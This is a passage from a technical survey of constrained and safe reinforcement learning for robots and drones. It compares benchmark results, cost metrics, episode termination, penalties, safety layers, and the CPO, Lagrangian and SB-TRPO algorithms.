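| Push | Pushes a block to a target | The same as in Goal |
| Circle | Drives around a centre at a set distance | Leaving the permitted area or entering a hazard |
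| Velocity | Runs forward | Exceeding a speed limit |
| Height | Moves forward under an imaginary low ceiling | Rising above the height limit |
| Lift | Walks on six legs with some feet raised | Putting those feet on the floor |
| Pathway | Walks along a path on two legs | Stepping into a hazard, or falling |
| Reach | Moves a two-part arm to a target | Placing any part of the arm over a hazard |

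Each task has three levels of difficulty, which makes 24 tests. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms on each test for 500 million steps and repeated every run with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run. They averaged the final policy's results over 128 episodes and counted the policy as safe if its average cost was below 25. The algorithm with the highest reward among the safe ones won the test.

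| Algorithm | How it treats cost | Tests passed as safe | Wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the cost is over budget | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Limits each policy update and bounds the expected cost | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and lowering cost | 58% | 3 |
| Lagrangian PPO | Adjusts a penalty weight up or down | 96% | 2 |
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
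| PPO-PID | Adjusts the weight with a formula from control engineering | 79% | 1 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | Subtracts the cost from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 25% | 1 |

Tomilin and colleagues consider P3O and FOCOPS the strongest methods and Lagrangian PPO the safest, though its reward is often low. But very small differences in cost can change the count of wins. On the easiest Goal task, FOCOPS had a reward of 37.2 but failed because its cost of 25.1 was over the budget, so Lagrangian PPO won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. The uncertainty on this task is around 5%, or more than one unit of cost, so the difference of 0.2 could easily be chance. Such near misses are common because many of these methods steer the average cost towards the budget.

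Some wins are also weak evidence of safety. P3O won the hardest Lift test with a reward of 0.1, compared with 15.6 for unconstrained PPO. PPO's two wins came on tests where its cost happened to stay below 25, even though it ignored the constraint.

Results also depend on algorithm settings and the number of random seeds. Changing one general PPO setting raised three algorithms' rewards on the easiest Push task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. With three seeds, as Ray and colleagues used, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the mean, compared with 22% for five seeds. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, which made the results look more certain than they were.

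Final scores also don't measure what happened during training. P3O learned faster than Lagrangian PPO and PPO-PID on five of the eight easiest tests, but it went over the budget by the largest amount on seven of the eight. On the speed-limit task, its average excess during training was larger than the budget.

### What a budget of 25 permits

If each unit of cost is a separate collision, a drone that collides 24 times in every episode passes CRAX's test. If the cost instead counts unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode, two different drones could average 25. One spends 25 steps inside a hazard on every flight, so none of its flights are free of violations. The other spends one flight in 40 entirely inside a hazard and flies the rest cleanly, so 97.5% of its flights are free of violations.

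A budget of 25 may be acceptable for a zone that is merely undesirable, but a real drone may not survive its first collision with a wall. An undiscounted budget of 0.01, which is 2,500 times smaller, guarantees at most a 1% chance of violation.

The numbers are even higher during training. An agent that takes exactly the limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 will take 250,000 unsafe steps in a run of 10 million steps and 12.5 million in a run of 500 million.

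Tomilin and colleagues also trained Lagrangian PPO with budgets of 15 and 35. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. If this pattern continues below 15, results at a budget of 25 understate how much reward an agent would lose under a hard constraint.

### Measures that can disagree

*Average cost* is the mean total cost per episode of the final policy. *Cost rate* is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps. Ray and colleagues prefer the rate to a total because it can be compared across runs of different lengths, but they acknowledge that a very long run can average away early harm. CRAX's measure of violation during training counts only the cost above the budget, so it is zero for an agent with a cost of 24 in every training episode.

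Algorithms that aim for zero violations, such as SB-TRPO, need stricter measures. *Safety probability* is the share of episodes with no violation. *Safe reward* is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

For example, take two imaginary agents, each tested in five episodes. Agent A has costs of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100 and returns of 20, 18, 22, 20 and 30. Agent B has costs of 6, 3, 0, 9 and 2 and returns of 25, 24, 21, 27 and 23. The cost rates in the table are also invented.

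| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average return | 22 | 24 | B |
| Average cost | 20 | 4 | B |
| Cost rate over training | 0.03 | 0.05 | A |
| Safety probability | 80% | 20% | A |
| Safe reward | 16 | 4.2 | A |

Both agents meet a budget of 25. If any violation destroys the drone, A is much better. If the harm grows with the time spent in the zone, as with exposure to radiation, B is better. None of these measures depends on whether the unsafe steps come in a row, so checking a limit on consecutive steps requires a separate count.

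A *Pareto front* compares agents on two measures without reducing them to a single score. It contains every agent that no other agent beats on one measure without being worse on the other. Only B is on the front for average return and average cost, but both agents are on it if safety probability replaces average cost. On CRAX's easiest Goal task, the front for reward and cost includes PPO with a fixed penalty, which had a reward of 27.1 and a cost of 10.2. A pass mark of 25 for cost gives this agent no credit for having a cost well below the mark.

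The safe reward metric works only if returns are positive. In Drone2D every return is negative, so a drone that crashes on every flight would score zero, which is higher than the score of a drone that always reaches its goal.

Estimating safety probability also takes many test flights. If a policy completes n independent flights without a collision, its true collision risk is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. This upper limit is 2.3% after 128 collision-free flights and 0.1% after about 3,000, but it never reaches zero.

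### Violations between two checks

A simulator that checks the robot's position once per time step can miss a violation between two checks. In Drone2D, one of the circles has its centre at (5.5, 8) and a radius of 3.5. Suppose the drone's own push and a strong gust carry it from (8.96, 7.45) to (8.96, 8.55) in one step. Both points are 3.503 units from the centre, just outside the circle, but about 96% of the straight line between them lies inside, so a check at only the two endpoints misses the violation.

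For a step of length L and a circle of radius R, with L no greater than 2R, the deepest crossing that such a check can miss is

R − √(R² − L²/4)

The longest possible step in Drone2D is 1.56 units, which gives a depth of 0.09, so the checks miss only shallow cuts. The problem is worse when the region is narrow compared with the step. A drone flying at 10 m/s moves 1 metre between checks if its position is checked ten times a second. If it flies straight across a forbidden strip half a metre wide, the check misses the crossing about half the time. A policy that crosses the strip once on 10% of its flights would then have a measured safety probability of about 95% instead of 90%. At 20 m/s the check would miss three in four crossings, so training on these costs would encourage crossing at high speed.

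Checking more often helps quickly. With four equally spaced checks per step, the deepest missed cut in Drone2D falls by a factor of about 16, to 0.005 units. If the path between two positions is straight, the simulator can also calculate the shortest distance from the whole line to the centre and miss nothing. A third option is to keep one check per step but enlarge the circle to a radius of

√(R² + L²/4)

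With the circle enlarged, any step that touches the original circle has at least one endpoint inside the larger one. In Drone2D, this increases the radius from 3.5 to 3.59 and narrows the corridor from 3 units to 2.83, but it also causes some false alarms.

The same problem can also arise in space. In CRAX's Reach task, the simulator tests only separate points along the arm, so the arm can overlap the edge of a hazard between two of these points without any recorded cost.

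## Simulation experiments on termination, penalties and distance terms

Two algorithms compared on a benchmark usually differ in several ways, so one cannot tell from their scores which difference mattered. A more direct test of the theory is to change one part of the training signal, such as the rule for ending episodes, the size of a penalty or a distance term, and keep the rest fixed. Only some of the published experiments isolate a single change in this way.

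### Ending the episode at the first violation

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) turned termination into a complete training method. It converts a CMDP into an *early-terminated MDP*, which has the same states, actions and rewards until the agent's total cost in the episode exceeds the budget. The agent then moves to a terminal state and receives a final reward r_e, which is normally negative. The state must include the cost so far unless the budget is zero, in which case the first violation ends the episode.

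They prove that if r_e is low enough, the best policy for the early-terminated problem is also the best policy for the constrained one. A policy that stays within the budget never triggers termination, so it has the same return in both problems. Any other policy collects some reward, breaks the constraint and receives r_e, so a low enough r_e makes every such policy worse than the best safe one. For episodes of H steps and rewards in a range that includes zero, any r_e below −H·(r_max − r_min) is enough. This is the minmax penalty of Nangue Tasse and colleagues with a diameter of H and a controllability of 1.

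The proof assumes that the environment and the policy are deterministic. In the earlier example of a drone with two routes and a budget of 0.25, the best CMDP policy chooses between the routes at random and gets an average return of 7. The early-terminated version cuts off every flight on the short route, so the best remaining return is 6. With a budget of zero, both problems have the same solution.

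Termination also restricts what the agent sees, a problem Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. In a maze with strips of lava, an agent that explores at random soon touches one and the episode ends, so most of its data come from near the starting point. To help the agent generalise to places it has rarely visited, they propose Context TD3, which adds a recurrent network to TD3, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience. The network summarises the last few states, actions and rewards, and both the policy and the value estimate take this summary as an input.

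Context TD3 succeeded in 10 out of 10 runs on an easy maze and 8 out of 10 on a hard one. Plain TD3 succeeded in 2 on each, CPO in 4 and 0, and Lagrangian PPO in 3 and 1. The agent lost 0.1 per step until it reached the target, where it gained 30 per step, and the final penalty r_e was −10. An agent that has not yet found the target loses 3.2 by wandering for the full 32 steps, so without a final penalty it would do better to walk into the lava at once. A penalty of 10 removes that incentive, although the general bound for this maze is 963.

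Context TD3 also has a memory that the other methods lack, so these scores do not isolate the effect of termination. A cleaner test used three simulated walking robots, with and without ending the episode when the robot fell. Both TD3 and Context TD3 learned to walk only when falls ended the episode. But the best walking policy does not fall even without termination, so termination mainly saves the learner from collecting data on a fallen robot. The result therefore provides little evidence about how termination works for regions that the agent would gain by entering.

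Sun and colleagues tested that harder case on three tasks with budgets of 25, 50 and 0.1, including two from Safety Gym. They trained Context TD3 as if each budget were zero. On the task with a budget of 50, they also trained a version that could spend the budget and took the remaining budget and time as inputs. Training with a zero budget gave lower cost and higher reward. A tighter budget cannot raise the best achievable reward, so the higher reward must have come from easier learning. Lowering r_e made the policies more cautious, with slightly lower cost and reward, as the theory of penalties predicts.

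They also give a case where the zero-budget shortcut fails. If a ring of costly states surrounds the agent and the budget allows one crossing, an agent whose episodes end at the ring can never learn what to do outside it.

### When abrupt endings stop exploration

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) offers a less favourable test, with six tasks built on the video game Doom and camera images as input. The tests below use discrete actions, so they are only indirect evidence about continuous control. In the *soft* mode, a violation adds cost and the episode usually continues. For example, an agent that steps on lava loses a little health. In the *hard* mode, the first violation ends the episode with a large cost or causes a severe setback in the game. For example, touching lava is fatal, and an agent that picks up too many weapons drops them all.

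The table gives average results on the easiest level over five runs.

| Task | PPO reward, soft | PPO reward, hard | Lagrangian PPO reward, soft | Lagrangian PPO reward, hard | Lagrangian PPO cost, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry weapons to a base | 9.68 | 13.97 | 7.51 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Collect items among lava | 51.64 | 15.47 | 42.40 | 1.15 | 12.49 |
| Collect health items, avoid poison | 50.78 | 18.09 | 36.37 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
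| Shoot enemies, spare bystanders | 78.61 | 10.12 | 29.09 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Climb down a cave | 243.42 | 38.40 | 147.24 | 194.4 | 0.65 |
| Detonate barrels, spare bystanders | 29.67 | 3.73 | 21.49 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

In the hard mode, Lagrangian PPO got almost no reward on five of the six tasks and still incurred some cost on all but one. PPO with a fixed penalty had a reward below 1 on four tasks. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that the consequences of risky exploration make both methods too cautious. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a half-trained drone does better by hovering than by practising if the crash penalty is large. However, the hard mode changes both the cost of a violation and its consequences, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of termination.

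The cave task is the exception. Lagrangian PPO learned to climb down with hardly any falls and earned more than in the soft mode. PPO, which ignores costs, jumped at the start, collected 38.40 for the first drop and died. Discounting can explain why termination did not deter the jump, even though a full descent earns five times as much. The agent uses γ = 0.99 and makes 525 decisions in a full episode. If the full reward of 194.4 arrives evenly over that time, its discounted value is only about 37, slightly less than the immediate reward for jumping.

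Discounting is probably not the whole explanation. PPO with a fixed penalty still jumped, even though it lost 10 for each fall, which should have made climbing the better choice. It may never have climbed far enough to discover this.

### Separating the ending from the reset

Ending an episode at a collision removes later reward from the value target and moves the robot to a new starting point. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on driving without resets, describes the first effect for Q-learning. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the first effect and varied the second.

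The simulated robot uses a laser scanner to navigate to a goal. It receives a reward of 10 for arriving, −10 for a collision and a small reward for progress. The value target treats every collision as terminal, but the robot stays where it is and tries again until it has collided K times. The algorithm discards the first collision-free step after a collision so that later rewards do not affect the values of states before the collision. The network, rewards and amount of training are the same in every condition.

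With K = 2, the success rate over ten runs rose from 93% to 96% on the training map and from 74% to 80% on an unseen one. The robot reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% at least 36.7% sooner than with immediate resets. With K = 50 it did worse than with immediate resets throughout training, probably because a stuck robot fills its memory with near-identical collisions. In this task, the robot learns to avoid collisions because the value is cut off, and resetting the robot after every collision deprives it of useful practice in tight spots. Even the best version still collided or ran out of time in one attempt in five on the unseen map.

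A gentler form of termination lets the simulation continue after a violation and reduces the value of later rewards instead of removing it. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a violation with cost c multiplies the discount factor by exp(−λ·c). With λ = 1, a cost of 1 reduces the value of all later rewards to 37% of what it would have been.

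The signs of the rewards matter here too. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that a method of this type also shrinks penalties. If a robot receives −5 for jerky movement and a violation scales its rewards by 0.1, the penalty falls to −0.5, so the robot is penalized less for jerky movement while it violates the constraint. The paper avoids this by making every reward term non-negative. This agrees with the theory that termination deters an agent only when the agent would lose positive future reward. However, positive rewards can make an agent delay reaching its goal, as with the survival bonus in Drone2D.

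The termination rule can also change which trained policy performs better. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) tested controllers for a group of robots under two rules, without retraining them. When robots could recover from collisions, the controller found by CEM, a search method, explored 20.38 sectors on average, and its rival explored 19.44. When a collision stopped a robot permanently, the CEM controller explored only 11.48 sectors, fewer than its rival. Robots that risk collisions explore more if they can recover, but a robot that stops permanently blocks the others.

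### How the size of a penalty changes behaviour

In the soft mode of HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues multiplied the cost by a weight of 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2 and subtracted it from the reward. On the task with health items and poison, as the weight increased, cost fell from 50 to 23, 6 and 0.03, while reward fell from 95 to 57, 18 and zero, with the agent no longer collecting anything at the largest weight.

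In the cave task, by contrast, cost was 408 at a weight of 0.1 and 399 at 0.5, then dropped to 2.3 at a weight of 1. The theory predicts both patterns. The agent in the cave mostly has one choice, between jumping and climbing, and it switches to climbing when the penalty exceeds the gain from jumping. Among poison items, the agent faces many small choices with different gains, so it gives up these gains one by one as the penalty rises.

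The direction of the reward changes in this sweep is more reliable than their size. At a weight of 1, the sweep lists a reward of 18.30 on the poison task, but the main results list 28.21 for what should be the same setting.

In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) varied the penalty on a task where a cart balances a pole without letting it tilt or swing too far. They found it hard to trade performance against safety by adjusting the penalty, because a small one may not make the policy cautious and an excessive one may leave the agent too conservative to explore.

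A sweep also has to be fine enough to find the useful range. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its penalty baselines weights of 1 and 1,000, with nothing in between. If such baselines fail, a well-chosen penalty might still have worked.

### Penalising closeness

A penalty for contact is the same whether the robot clears an obstacle by a millimetre or a metre. If detours cost time, the best policy should therefore skim the surface. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tested this on a simulated robot arm that reaches past two pillars with a radius of 3 cm. The arm never observes the pillars, which drift by up to 1.5 cm either way, but their average positions are always the same. It loses 0.2 for each step inside a pillar. The distance term subtracts up to 1.5 more at each step within 8 cm of the surface:

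1.5·( (8 − d) / 8 )²

where d is the clearance in centimetres. The term depends on the arm's position, not on the change in its distance, so the shaping theorem does not protect the original optimum. Hao intends it to change the optimum.

With the term, the arm's closest approach to a pillar averaged 47.9 mm, compared with 9.6 mm without it. When the pillars were the same size as in training, the share of attempts that reached the goal without a collision was similar, at 94.3% with the term and 92.5% without it. The difference was much larger when Hao enlarged the pillars to a radius of 5.5 cm without retraining. The share was then 89.4% with the term and 9.5% without it.

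The margin made the path about 19% longer. At the end of training, the arm also reached its goal less often, in 93.5% of attempts compared with 99.0% without the term.

The full reward also discourages the arm from passing over the pillars. When Hao kept that part and removed only the distance term, the clearance fell to 8.4 mm, so the distance term accounts for the margin. Raising the contact penalty instead did not reproduce it:

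| Reward | Contact penalty per step | Runs | Clearance | Success without collision, 3 cm pillars | Success without collision, 5.5 cm pillars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No distance term | 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| No distance term | 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| No distance term | 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| With distance term | 0.2 | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

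A penalty of 10 reduced collisions from 6.5% to 1.0% with pillars of the size used in training. Because the pillars drift at random, keeping some clearance lowers the risk of contact, and a larger penalty justifies taking a longer path to do so. But the penalty gives no incentive to keep more clearance than the drift requires. With the largest pillars, all 30 runs that used the distance term kept a success rate of at least 50%, compared with 2 of the 10 runs that used a penalty of 10.

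Hao's design is unusually clean, but it covers only one task with a fixed layout. The distance term is also strong, subtracting about 1.16 per step at a clearance of 9.6 mm, nearly six times the default penalty for being inside a pillar.

In preliminary runs, Hao ended the episode at a collision, and without the distance term the arm eventually collided in every episode. The reward is the likely cause. At every step, the arm loses reward equal to its distance to the goal in metres plus 0.05. If it hovers 0.3 metres away for 100 steps, it loses about 22 with γ = 0.99. Until it learns to reach the goal, it loses far less by hitting a pillar, which ends the episode and takes away only another 0.2. Drone2D has the same fault.

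### Safety margins against a safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, compared a cruder distance penalty with a method that corrects actions. In two of their tasks, a ball follows a moving target inside a box, and in the other two, a spaceship with thrusters flies to a target between walls. Crossing a boundary ends the episode. The penalty applied anywhere within a margin M of a boundary. It was 1 per step for the ball and 1,000 for the spaceship, the same scale as the task rewards.

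They tried margins of 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20 and 0.23, with ten runs each, and followed every training episode with a test episode. At every margin, a significant share of the test episodes ended in a violation. The number of violations did not rise or fall steadily as the margin grew, and the best margin differed between tasks. The best margin improved on having no penalty for the ball, but for the spaceship it was worse than no penalty and led to very negative returns.

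Termination may have contributed to the spaceship's failure. Suppose the ship is inside the margin and needs six steps to get out but would hit the wall in two. Leaving incurs 6,000 in penalties, while crashing ends the episode and incurs only 2,000. The reward of 1,000 for reaching the target is smaller than the difference, so a penalty meant to prevent crashes gives crashing the higher return. A separate penalty for hitting the wall might have fixed this, but Dalal and colleagues did not test one.

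Their alternative, the *safety layer*, sits between the policy and the environment. For each constraint it uses a measured quantity c(s), such as minus the distance to a wall, that must stay at or below a limit C. A small neural network g learns from recorded steps how the action changes this quantity:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

The prediction may depend on the state in a complicated way, but it is linear in the action. When the policy proposes an action a₀, the layer looks for the nearest action whose predicted c(s′) is within the limit. For one constraint, the answer has a closed form:

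λ = max{ 0, ( g·a₀ + c(s) − C ) / (g·g) } and a = a₀ − λ·g

For example, a drone is 0.3 units from a wall on its right and must stay at least 0.1 units away, so c(s) = −0.3 and C = −0.1. Each action moves it by half the action's value, which gives g = (0.5, 0). The policy proposes (1, 0.4), which would take the drone through the wall. The formula gives λ = 1.2 and a corrected action of (0.4, 0.4). The drone ends up exactly 0.1 units from the wall, and its movement along the wall is unchanged.

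With several constraints, the layer computes λ for each and applies only the largest correction. This is exact if at most one constraint is active at a time. Suppose the drone is also 0.3 units below a ceiling and the policy proposes (1, 1). Both constraints need equally large corrections, but the layer makes only one, so the drone ends up 0.2 units past the other surface. Dalal and colleagues report no trouble near corners in their tasks. In Drone2D, both constraints could be active in the notch where two circles overlap.

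The layer also predicts only one step ahead. If a spaceship is moving too fast to stop before the boundary, no correction of the next action can keep it from crossing. Dalal and colleagues therefore start correcting early, 0.1 units from the boundary for the ball and 0.05 for the spaceship. This works only if the margin covers the stopping distance. The formula doesn't limit the size of the corrected action either, so the action may exceed what the motors can deliver.

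With the layer, the agent committed no violations in any of the ten runs on any of the four tasks. It also learned faster, and on the spaceship tasks it was the only version that learned. The layer did not reduce reward on those tasks, because crashes had been preventing the agent from finding the target.

Dalal and colleagues chose the best margin from the same runs they then compared with the layer, which favours the margin penalty. But they tried only one penalty size per domain, and the layer had training data that the penalty method lacked, both of which favour the layer. Those data came from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, which ended at any violation. The count of zero therefore excludes crashes during data collection.

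### The layer on harder tasks, and budgets of zero

Zhang and colleagues tested the safety layer again, alongside their own method, the Unrolling Safety Layer (USL). USL learns Q_c(s, a), the expected discounted cost after taking action a in state s, and tries to keep it at or below 0.1 everywhere. With γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen breaks this limit if it is fewer than about 229 steps away, so USL accounts for violations much further ahead than the older layer does. But the limit also permits a one in ten chance of an immediate violation.

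USL works in two stages. The first trains the policy to maximise

Q(s, a) − 5·max{ 0, Q_c(s, a) − 0.1 }

where Q is the expected return. The second stage corrects the proposed action while the agent is running. If the predicted cost is above the limit, USL moves the action a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this up to 20 times. No component of the action changes by more than 0.05 per step.

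The table shows the percentage of unsafe steps after training on five of their six tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Task | TD3, no constraint | Safety layer | USL | Change in return, USL against TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.34% | 12.73% | 0.63% | −30% |
| Cart balancing a pole | 12.89% | 6.98% | 0.00% | −4% |
| Drone following a path | 48.40% | 18.79% | 0.17% | −3% |
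| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.56% | 6.28% | 0.17% | From 0.16 to 0.96 |
| Driving in traffic | 3.81% | 2.59% | 0.85% | −9% |

On the sixth task, navigation in Safety Gym, the safety layer barely reduced the share of unsafe steps, from TD3's 5.41% to 5.17%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the layer's linear model and to its looking only a short way ahead. Their test was also harder than the original by Dalal and colleagues, who supplied distances to the boundaries. Here the only signal was 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so the layer had no warning as the agent approached a boundary. It also had to learn its model during training instead of beforehand. The poor results therefore apply to this version of the layer and do not contradict the earlier ones.

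Removing one stage of USL at a time gives a cleaner comparison. On the speed-limit task, the share of unsafe steps was 0.63% with both stages, 5.05% with only the trained penalty and 38.87% with only the correction. Small corrections work when the proposed action is already nearly safe, but an unconstrained runner proposes actions that are far from safe. On the drone task, either stage alone brought the share below 1%. However, the paper's figures for that task are inconsistent, since it reports 48.40% unsafe steps for the unconstrained drone in the main results and 24.20% in the comparison of stages.

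Zhang and colleagues also used the pole task to test methods that limit the total cost of an episode. They set that limit to zero for CPO, Lagrangian PPO and Lagrangian TRPO. All three failed to improve their policies and still had a cost above zero, while USL reached zero by the end of training. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent easily exceeds a limit on total cost when an episode lasts thousands of steps, and that the total does not show which action was at fault.

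This supports the earlier point that a budget of zero is simple to state but hard to meet for an algorithm that works from estimates. It does not prove that limits on every state are better, because the test covers one task and USL, unlike the other three methods, also reuses stored experience. USL's own limit was also above zero, at 0.1, which leaves some room for errors in the estimated cost. When Zhang and colleagues raised it to 1, however, USL no longer reached zero violations.

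## Simulation comparisons of algorithms that aim at zero violations

Researchers designed CPO and the Lagrangian methods for budgets above zero. Much of their failure at a budget of zero in Zhang and colleagues' test comes from how they update a policy.

### A multiplier that puts a price on cost

A Lagrangian method looks for the policy that maximises

J_r − λ·( J_c − d )

where J_r is the expected return, J_c the expected cost and d the budget. The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy at the current price, as if λ were an ordinary penalty. It then adjusts the price according to how far the policy is over or under budget, with a step size η:

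λ ← max{ 0, λ + η·( J_c − d ) }

The drone in the earlier example can take a short route (return 10, cost 1) or a long one (return 6, cost 0). With a multiplier λ on cost, the short route is worth 10 − λ and the long one 6, so the drone takes the short route until λ reaches 4. With a budget of 0.25, λ rises while the drone takes the short route and falls while it takes the long one. λ settles around 4, and the drone keeps switching between the two routes.

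With a budget of zero, J_c − d is never negative, so the Lagrange multiplier can never fall. This is harmless once the drone can fly both routes, because the long one is best at any multiplier above 4. It does harm earlier in training, when the drone crashes often and every crash raises the multiplier. In the earlier Drone2D example, hovering scored better than practising once the crash penalty passed about 2.3. A drone that starts hovering for this reason stops crashing, but the multiplier stays where it is, so the drone has no reason to practise again.

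Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) conclude in *SB-TRPO* that at a zero budget the result depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. A small value can permit unsafe behaviour, while a large one can make the agent permanently overcautious. In their own tests, the multiplier of Lagrangian PPO started at 0.001 and had a learning rate of 0.035. If it rises by 0.035 per round, it passes 2.8 after 80 of the 1,000 training rounds. On one of their navigation tasks, the final policy collected an average reward of 2.8 per episode, so from then on the penalty for a single unsafe step would outweigh the reward from an average episode.

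### The best update within a trust region

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, has no price. It looks for the best new policy among those that are close to the current one, because data from the current policy say little about very different policies. The measure of closeness is the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies choose every action with the same probability and grows as they differ. The *trust region* is the set of policies within a KL divergence of δ from the current policy π_k. Each CPO update solves

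maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d and KL(π_k, π) ≤ δ

If no policy in the trust region is within budget, CPO takes a *recovery step*, which ignores reward and lowers J_c as far as the region allows. A policy with a cost of 40 may need only a few recovery steps to meet a budget of 25, but if the budget is zero, an agent that sometimes makes mistakes may never leave recovery.

Wagner and colleagues show the damage with a two-state example, retold here with a drone at the mouth of a corridor. The drone enters with probability p and otherwise stays outside. Once inside, it turns into the wall with probability q and otherwise flies on safely. Its return is proportional to p and its expected cost to p·q, so the best policy has p = 1 and q = 0. A recovery step can lower the cost by reducing p or q, and reducing both lowers it fastest. Wagner and colleagues prove that p can never rise under CPO.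 Raising p would add cost and use up some of the permitted KL divergence, so leaving p unchanged is always better.

The loss in return can be large. With very small recovery steps and γ close to 1, (1 − q)·p/(1 − p) stays constant, so a drone that starts with p = q = 1/2 ends near p = 1/3 and q = 0, with a third of the best return. A drone that flies worse at the start, with p = 1/2 and q = 0.9, ends near p = 1/11 and becomes perfectly safe mostly by staying out of the corridor.

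### Demanding only part of the achievable cost reduction

SB-TRPO, short for safety-biased trust region policy optimisation, changes what each update must achieve. Let c* be the lowest expected cost of any policy in the trust region. The update solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_k) − β·( J_c(π_k) − c* ) and KL(π_k, π) ≤ δ

The *safety bias* β, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the largest cost reduction that any nearby policy offers which the new policy must achieve. If the current cost is 40, the best nearby policy has a cost of 36 and β is 0.75, the new policy must have a cost of at most 37. The algorithm picks the policy with the highest return among those that meet this limit. At least one policy always meets it, so the algorithm needs no separate recovery step. With β = 1, the rule is the same as CPO with a budget of zero, except that it breaks ties in favour of reward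 where CPO would take a recovery step.

In the corridor example with p = q = 1/2 and β = 0.75, a small update of this kind raises p slightly, but nearly all of the change is a decrease in q.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that repeated exact updates bring the expected cost down to its minimum. If β is below 1, the return also converges to the highest return of any policy with that minimum cost. The cost never rises from one update to the next, so it converges. If its limit were above the minimum, mixing a little of a safer policy into the current one would give a policy inside the trust region with a lower cost. Even a fraction β of that reduction would eventually take the cost below the limit, which is a contradiction.

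The argument for the return is similar. If a nearby policy has minimal cost and a higher return than the current policy, mixing a share β of it into the current policy gives a policy that meets the cost requirement and has a higher return. The updates therefore cannot settle at anything worse than the best return. The argument fails for β = 1 because the mixture then contains nothing of the current policy, and the corridor example shows that it must fail in this case.

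The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it assumes that the algorithm can compute every expected return and cost exactly. A neural network controlling a robot satisfies neither that assumption nor the one about finitely many states. The practical algorithm therefore computes two steps of the permitted size, one that raises reward as fast as possible and one that lowers cost as fast as possible, and blends them:

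step = (1 − μ)·(reward step) + μ·(cost step)

Let x be the predicted change in cost from the reward step and y the predicted reduction from the cost step. The smallest share μ that meets the requirement is

μ = ( x + β·y ) / ( x + y )

or zero if the reward step alone lowers cost by enough. If the reward step would add 1 unit of cost, the cost step would remove 4 and β is 0.75, then μ = 4/5. The blend changes the cost by 0.2·1 − 0.8·4 = −3, which is exactly 75% of the possible reduction.

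A second theorem covers this blend. If the step is small enough and the gradients are exact, the cost falls, and the return does not fall as long as the cost step does not reduce reward. If the cost step does reduce reward, the blend can too. For example, if the reward step gains 2 units of reward and the cost step loses 1, the blend above changes the reward by 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4.

The blend is also cruder than the exact update. In the corridor example, it first lowers p, as CPO does, and starts to raise p only when q has fallen to about a tenth.

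### SB-TRPO against ten other algorithms

Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Five are navigation tasks at the hardest level, in which a Point or Car robot circles, pushes a box or drives to goals. The other two have speed limits. They trained each algorithm for 20 million steps with five random seeds and gave all ten competing algorithms a budget of zero. The table shows the safety probability and then the safe reward, which counts episodes with a violation as zero.

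| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | Lagrangian PPO | Lagrangian TRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 86%, 7.5 | 81%, 11 |
| Point Push | 79%, 0.33 | 77%, −1.2 | 59%, −0.29 | 78%, −0.49 |
| Car Push | 71%, 0.38 | 93%, −1.3 | 65%, −0.13 | 89%, −0.19 |
| Point Goal | 68%, 1.6 | 86%, −1.3 | 47%, 1.3 | 79%, 0.09 |
| Car Goal | 66%, 1.4 | 82%, −0.73 | 45%, 1.2 | 75%, 0.23 |
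| Hopper with speed limit | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 58%, 510 | 60%, 72 |
| Swimmer with speed limit | 98%, 48 | 99%, −3.8 | 57%, 18 | 33%, 1.3 |

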